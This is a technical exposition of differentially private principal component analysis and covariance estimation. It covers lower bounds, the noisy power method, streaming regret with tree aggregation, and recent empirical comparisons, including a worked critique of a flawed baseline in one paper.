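A counting argument explains why the loss for a single direction rises from order √n to order n under pure privacy. In n dimensions there are e^(cn) directions, for some constant c, with an angle of at least 60 degrees between any two. Each direction u defines a table of m people whose rows all equal u. An answer that captures 90% of a table's variance must lie within about 18 degrees of u or −u, so no single answer can do this for two of the tables.

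Suppose a purely private method gives a good answer for each table at least half the time. Replacing m rows can turn any of the tables into any other, and it changes the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^(εm). So on any single table, the method must give each of the e^(cn) kinds of answer with probability at least e^(−εm)/2. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so m must be at least about cn/ε. If m is smaller, the method loses a tenth of m on some table. For m just below the limit, that loss is of order n/ε.

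Kapralov and Talwar studied this setting in 2013. According to Tsfadia, they used a variant of the exponential mechanism, which picks an answer at random, with much higher probability for answers that capture more variance.

A positive δ weakens the counting argument because the allowance for δ grows exponentially with the number of replaced rows. For column averages, Steinke and Ullman showed in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2015) that a private method needs at least order √(n ln(1/δ))/ε people. Their proof gives each codeword to a group of people. At δ = e^(−n), the bound becomes n/ε, the same order as under pure privacy.

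Under pure privacy, the error from publishing the whole covariance matrix is no larger, in order of magnitude, than the error from finding one direction. *On Purely Private Covariance Estimation* (D'Orsi and Novikov, 2026) adds a random matrix Z whose probability density falls exponentially with the sum of its singular values. Replacing one row changes AᵀA by a matrix whose singular values sum to at most 2. With high probability, the spectral norm of Z is at most 3n/ε. For 10,000 attributes and ε = 0.5, that bound is 60,000, while Gaussian noise calibrated for replacing a row with δ = 10⁻⁶ has a spectral norm of about 3,000. No purely private method can improve on the order n/ε when m is at least n²/ε. For smaller tables, the best possible spectral error is unknown.

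### Low coherence and single entries

Like Hardt and Roth, Hardt and Price (2014) protected single matrix entries and assumed low coherence, meaning that the weight of each singular vector is spread evenly across its coordinates. They used a noisy version of the power method. The power method starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix and rescales it, which turns it towards the top eigenvector. Hardt and Price added Gaussian noise after every multiplication to make it private.

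When one entry of the matrix changes by 1, the product of the matrix and the current vector changes by only the value of one coordinate of that vector. If the vector's weight is spread evenly, each coordinate has size about 1/√n, so adding noise of this size to each of the product's n coordinates is enough for privacy. The length of the noise vector therefore does not grow with n.

D'Orsi and Novikov (2025), in *Tight Differentially Private PCA via Matrix Coherence*, point out that this guarantee requires all the singular vectors to be spread out, even if the analyst wants only the first k. Their algorithm requires this only of the top-k subspace. The improvement matters when each row is random noise plus a random multiple of a hidden, evenly spread direction. In the hardest such case that ordinary PCA can still solve, their error is about 1/√n. The earlier bound is about (m/n³)^(1/4), which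 grows with the number of people, m, and is useless once m far exceeds n³.

The lower bound for whole rows holds even when tables are required to have low coherence. In the hard table for one direction, the padding makes the entries of the top singular vectors almost equal in size, so their coherence is at most 16/15, where the minimum possible is 1.

### Gaussian and sparse data

If the rows are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, a method can protect whole rows with fewer people than the Gaussian mechanism needs. When the attributes have variances near 1, a row has length about √n and can change AᵀA by about n. The Gaussian mechanism then adds noise with a norm of order n^(3/2)/ε. If λ₁ is of order m, the mechanism needs about n^(3/2)/(αε) people to keep the loss to a fraction α of λ₁.

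Liu and colleagues (2022) reduced this to about n/α² + n/(αε) without assuming an eigengap, but their algorithm was too slow to be practical. In September 2026, Ene and Nguyen achieved the same number with an efficient noisy power method in *Gap-free Differentially Private PCA for Gaussian Data*. They developed the proofs with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and GPT 6 Astra. Gu and colleagues had solved the problem independently a few days earlier.

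In each step of Ene and Nguyen's algorithm, a person with row a contributes (a·x)a, where x is the current unit vector. If x were independent of a, the product a·x would be of order 1, and the contribution would have length about √n instead of n. Although x depends on everyone's data, including a, it is a private output, so an unusually large a·x is hardly more likely than it would be for someone outside the table. The algorithm can therefore cap the length of every contribution at about √n and almost never has to shorten one. It is private for any data, but its accuracy is guaranteed only for Gaussian data.

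The number of people required grows in proportion to n. Kumar, Pandey and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Curse of Dimensionality in Private Sparse Covariance Estimation and PCA* that this is unavoidable for ordinary PCA under approximate privacy. Earlier proofs of comparable bounds needed δ to be exponentially small in n.

Kumar and colleagues also asked whether sparsity helps. Suppose each attribute is correlated with only a few others, so that every row of the distribution's covariance matrix has at most s non-zero entries. Without privacy, about s² people are enough to estimate the matrix to a fixed accuracy in the spectral norm. For private estimation, they proved a lower bound of order s² + s√n people and gave an algorithm that needs about s² + s^(3/2)√n. Zhang (2026), in *Improved Private Sparse Covariance Estimation with Multiscale Threshold Tests*, gave an algorithm that matches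 the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The √n term remains because a sparse covariance matrix doesn't make individual records sparse. Even when all the attributes are independent, a person's record usually has n non-zero entries.

For PCA, the dimension n matters much less if there is an eigengap and the top eigenvector is also sparse. If that eigenvector has at most s non-zero entries, Kumar and colleagues need data from only about s⁴ people, and this number depends only logarithmically on n. If the eigenvector can be dense, pure privacy requires data from at least about n people, even when the covariance matrix is sparse. Whether approximate privacy also requires this many is an open question.

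## The streaming version and use in private machine learning

Dwork and colleagues also studied an online problem, in which rows arrive one at a time and the algorithm must choose a k-dimensional subspace before seeing each one. The reward for a row is its squared length after projection onto that subspace. OPT is the total reward of the best fixed subspace chosen in hindsight, which is λ₁ + … + λ_k for the complete table. The algorithm's regret is OPT minus its own total reward.

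The obvious strategy, using the top-k subspace of the rows seen so far, can fail completely. Suppose k = 1, the first row is (0.7, 0), and the later rows alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0). The leading direction is then always perpendicular to the next row, so the strategy gets no reward after the first row. Always using (1, 0), or always using (0, 1), would give a total reward of about m/2.

### Why privacy keeps regret low

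Kalai and Vempala's "follow the perturbed leader" method adds random noise to the running totals before picking the leader. For PCA, the running total is AᵀA for the rows so far, and its noisy version is the matrix Ĉ that Algorithm 1 releases. In the example above, noise much larger than 1 makes the chosen direction almost random. Each row then contributes about 1/2 on average, so the total is again about m/2.

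The general regret bound comes from comparing the algorithm with an imaginary one that uses the same noise matrix E but includes the next row in its total. Without noise, the imaginary algorithm would get at least as much reward as any fixed subspace, because at each step it picks the best subspace for all rows up to and including that next one. The noise reduces its reward by at most 2k‖E‖, the same quantity as in the worst-case bound for a complete table. This loss is of order k√n/ε₀, where ε₀ is the privacy parameter that sets the noise at a single step.

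The real algorithm's total lacks one row, so the two algorithms apply the Gaussian mechanism to neighbouring tables. Apart from a small δ, each outcome is therefore at most e^ε₀ times as likely for one as for the other. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the real algorithm loses at most a fraction of about ε₀ of the imaginary one's expected reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

regret ≤ ε₀ · OPT + k√n/ε₀.

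More noise makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The two terms are equal at ε₀ = n^(1/4) · √(k/OPT), which gives a regret of order √(k·OPT) · n^(1/4). The algorithm needs a rough value for OPT in advance to choose this ε₀. It can use m, which is never smaller than OPT, but the bound is then larger.

If the output must also be private, ε₀ can't exceed the permitted ε, so the bound requires OPT to be at least of order k√n/ε². Dwork and colleagues call the bound nearly optimal only when OPT is at most about k√n. At that limit the bound is about as large as OPT, so the optimality result doesn't settle whether a private algorithm could do better on longer streams.

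"Analyze Gauss" also states that its streaming algorithm has lower regret than all earlier non-private algorithms "of this type", meaning follow the perturbed leader, whose earlier versions for PCA used Laplace noise. Another non-private method, matrix multiplicative weights, has even lower regret. It gives every direction a weight that grows exponentially with the variance captured so far, and draws its subspace at random according to the weights. Warmuth and Kuzmin applied it to PCA in 2008.

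| Method | Order of regret | With k = 1, n = 10,000 and OPT = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed leader, Laplace noise | √(kn·OPT) | 100,000 |
| Perturbed leader, Gaussian noise | √(k·OPT) · n^(1/4) | 10,000 |
| Matrix multiplicative weights | √(k·OPT) | 1,000 |

### Keeping a whole stream private

A single noise matrix E is enough for low expected regret if the rows do not react to the algorithm's choices. But adding the same E to every total in a published stream does not protect privacy, because an observer can subtract one noisy total from the next, which cancels E and leaves aᵀa, where a is the newest person's row.

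Drawing fresh noise at every step prevents this, but the first row is included in every later total. With m = 1,024, one person can change each of the 1,024 published matrices by up to 1, for a combined change of up to √1,024 = 32. Each matrix therefore needs 32 times as much noise as a single release.

Tree aggregation, which Dwork, Naor, Pitassi and Rothblum introduced in 2010 and Chan, Shi and Song developed independently, needs much less. It groups the rows into blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, and adds noise once to the sum of each block. Each row belongs to one block of each size, so it contributes to 11 noisy sums. Any running total is the sum of at most 10 blocks. For example, the first 700 rows consist of blocks of 512, 128, 32, 16, 8 and 4.

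Changing one person's data can move the 11 sums by a combined Euclidean distance of at most √11, so each sum needs √11 times the usual noise. Adding 10 independent sums multiplies the noise by another √10, which makes it about 10.5 times that of a single release. With about a million rows, the factor is about 20.5 for the tree and 1,024 for fresh noise. Dwork and colleagues used this kind of correlated noise to make their online algorithm private, and its regret grew only by factors polynomial in log m.

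*On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (Aryanfard, Henzinger and Rostamkhani, 2026) reports an experiment on a stream in which each person contributes a row of attributes and a number to predict from them. The best-fitting coefficients depend on the data only through AᵀA and the products of the attributes with the numbers to be predicted. The algorithm keeps both up to date with tree aggregation and computes new coefficients after each arrival.

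The computation inverts the noisy matrix, which is unstable when the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA is small. The algorithm therefore estimates that eigenvalue privately and, if it is too small, regularises the matrix by adding a multiple of the identity. The table gives the average squared-error loss over each stream, in units of 10,000, for ε = 1. The three datasets cover the release years of songs, household electricity use and incomes in the US census.

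| Method | Songs | Electricity | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree aggregation | 6.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Tree aggregation, 1/16 of the regularisation | 2.7 | 0.31 | 1.1 |
| One-off private method, rerun at every step | 1,900 | 22,000 | 8,100 |
| Always predicting zero | 7.4 | 35 | 3.2 |
| No privacy | 0.65 | 0.003 | 0.85 |

Rerunning the one-off method splits the privacy budget among all the steps, and the result is hundreds or thousands of times worse than always predicting zero. The version of tree aggregation with a proven error bound only slightly beats that baseline on two of the datasets. Reducing its regularisation to 1/16, a value that Aryanfard and colleagues chose on synthetic data, helps considerably, but the resulting version has no matching accuracy proof. They set δ = 1/m, and the recommended 1/m² would increase the noise by a factor of about √2.

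### Recommendations and neural networks

Machine learning researchers used noisy covariance matrices before 2014. In *Differentially Private Recommender Systems* (2009), McSherry and Mironov adapted leading algorithms from the Netflix contest. They subtracted noisy averages for each film and each user from the ratings and limited the size of what remained. They then computed the covariances between films, giving less weight to users with many ratings, added noise, and combined the result with each user's own ratings. The system still predicted ratings better than Cinematch, Netflix's own algorithm at the time, with a meaningful privacy guarantee, although the guarantee covered single ratings rather than a user's whole row of ratings.

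*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) applied the 2014 algorithm to neural networks. Talwar and Zhang worked on both papers. The 2016 paper's main contribution was a way to train a network privately by limiting each example's effect on every training step and adding Gaussian noise. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network began with a private PCA layer. To build it, Abadi and colleagues took a random sample of the images, scaled each to length one, added Gaussian noise to AᵀA and kept the top 60 directions. Each image then entered the network as 60 numbers instead of 784 pixels.

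| ε, with δ = 10⁻⁵ | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 8 | 97% |
| No privacy | 98.3% |

These budgets cover both the PCA and the training. The PCA layer raised accuracy by about two percentage points and made training almost ten times faster. This is the two-step plan from the 2014 paper, with a neural network as the second private algorithm.

For colour photographs in the same paper, Abadi and colleagues replaced PCA with the first layers of a network trained on public images, and trained only the later layers privately. Much work since then has also relied on public pretraining, and PCA on the inputs did not become a standard part of private training. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters released in 2025, from scratch under differential privacy without such a projection. The training adds noise to the gradients, the numbers that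 determine how each step changes the model.

The noisy covariance matrix remains common in statistics on tabular data. Ferrando, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Private Adaptive Covariance Estimation via Gaussian Graphical Models*, credit the 2014 paper with pioneering the approach and call the method a core routine in many other algorithms. The credit is a little generous given the earlier proposal by Blum and colleagues, but the Gaussian version is now the usual baseline.

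### Recent tests against the Gaussian baseline

Ferrando and colleagues questioned adding the same noise to every entry. They assumed that an analyst knows only a separate range for each attribute, such as −1 to 1. With n attributes, a row can then have length up to √n, so replacing one person can change AᵀA by up to √2 · n. A single off-diagonal entry changes by at most 2. With 260 attributes, the noise for one entry can therefore be 184 times smaller than the noise for the full matrix under the same privacy budget.

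The PACE-GGM method first measures the diagonal with noise. It then repeatedly uses a private selection rule to choose an entry that its current estimate fits badly, measures that entry, and fills in the rest of the matrix. Many matrices may fit the measurements equally well, so the method picks the one whose Gaussian distribution has the greatest entropy. This choice assumes no more structure than the measurements require.

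PACE-GGM was compared with the Gaussian mechanism on 14 real datasets with 6 to 260 attributes. The privacy budgets ranged from very strict to very loose, equivalent to ε between about 0.07 and 34 at δ = 10⁻⁶. PACE-GGM was more accurate overall, especially with many attributes or strict privacy. At the loosest budget, it measured an average of 12 of the 15 off-diagonal pairs in a census dataset with six attributes, but only 39 of 33,670 in the dataset with 260.

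This advantage depends on how the analyst limits the rows. If every row has length at most one, as Dwork and colleagues assume, replacing a person changes the full matrix by at most √2 and a single entry by at most 1, so measuring only a few entries reduces the noise very little. The tests are evidence against converting loose limits on each attribute into a limit on row length. They are weaker evidence about how the mechanism performs when a tight limit on row length is available.

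In *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis*, Kim and Jung (2025) add Gaussian noise to a different matrix. They take the difference between every pair of people's rows, cap its length at a fixed maximum or scale it to length one, and average the outer products of the resulting vectors with themselves. For a broad family of distributions that includes the Gaussian and some with extremely heavy tails, this matrix has the same eigenvectors as the covariance matrix, in the same order.

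Their simulations used 5, 10 or 25 attributes and 250 to 2,000 people, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They drew the data from a Gaussian distribution, from a heavy-tailed one with no finite mean, and from a Gaussian in which a distant cluster replaced 5% of the people. Their method recovered the top two directions more accurately than the 2014 mechanism did in all three cases. With the distant cluster, the 2014 mechanism's error did not fall as the number of people grew.

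Ordinary PCA, which adds no privacy noise, would also pick the cluster's direction in that last case. The cluster lies at distance 25 in a direction of its own, where it adds about 0.05 × 0.95 × 25² ≈ 30 to the variance per person, while the two true directions have variances of only 10 and 5.

Kim and Jung's data preparation for the baseline also contributed. They divided every row by the length of the longest one, which leaves the outliers as dominant as before. The 2014 paper shortens only the rows that are longer than a set maximum. In the simulation with 10 attributes, a maximum length of 5 would leave most ordinary rows almost unchanged and cut the cluster's contribution to about 0.05 × 5² = 1.25. The cluster's direction would then no longer displace either of the true directions.

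### Storage, centring and row lengths

The mechanism has to store an n × n matrix and add noise to it. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the matrix has about 600,000 numbers. For the 17,770 films in the Netflix data, it has 316 million, which take up 2.5 gigabytes at eight bytes each. For a million attributes, it would take up eight terabytes. The noise fills in the zeros, so a sparse covariance matrix saves no space. A stream of 1,024 rows may require ten such matrices at once. The noisy power method avoids the problem by adding noise to products of the matrix with a few vectors.

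Centring the data is also difficult. AᵀA measures variation around zero, so if all the attributes are positive, as with pixel brightness, the top direction mostly reflects the average row. Subtracting the exact average makes every row depend on every person, and the choice of noise must account for this. Computing a private average uses part of the privacy budget. Kim and Jung tried using half the budget for this, but their results on heavy-tailed data were still worse than with pairwise differences, which cancel the average. Ferrando and colleagues avoided the issue in their experiments by treating the average as known.

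An analyst can also append a 1 to every row. The noisy matrix then includes the column totals, so the analyst can compute a centred version from it alone. The extra entry raises the maximum squared length of a row from 1 to 2, which doubles the noise.

The maximum row length must not depend on the data unless the analyst chooses it with a differentially private method. Dividing by the longest observed row lets one person change everyone's row. Suppose 500 people have the row (1, 0) and 500 have (−1, 0). The average is zero and the longest row has length 1, so centring and dividing leave the rows unchanged. Now replace one person's row with (0, 1,000). After centring, the longest row has length 999, and dividing by it shrinks everyone else's row to a length of about 0.0014. The first diagonal entry of the averaged covariance matrix falls from 1 to about 0.000001.

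Kim and Jung's version of the 2014 mechanism has this flaw. Their privacy proof uses the same longest length for both tables, so it bounds the change in the averaged matrix by 6/m, which is 0.006 here. The actual change is about 1. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise they add has a standard deviation of 0.058, far too little to hide a change of that size.

The released direction can reveal that the outlier is present. Without the outlier, the private top direction is almost always within about ten degrees of the first axis. With it, the noise overwhelms what is left of the data and the direction is almost uniformly random, so it lies more than 30 degrees from the axis about two-thirds of the time. The baseline therefore does not provide the stated privacy guarantee. Their own method avoids this problem by limiting each difference to a length fixed in advance.

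The noise grows with the square of the length limit, so a high limit adds a lot of noise, while a low one shortens many ordinary rows and can distort the principal directions. If nothing is known about typical lengths, part of the privacy budget can be used to estimate them. Kim and Jung tested this for their own method by using 5% of ε to compute a private quantile of the distances between people, and accuracy fell only slightly.
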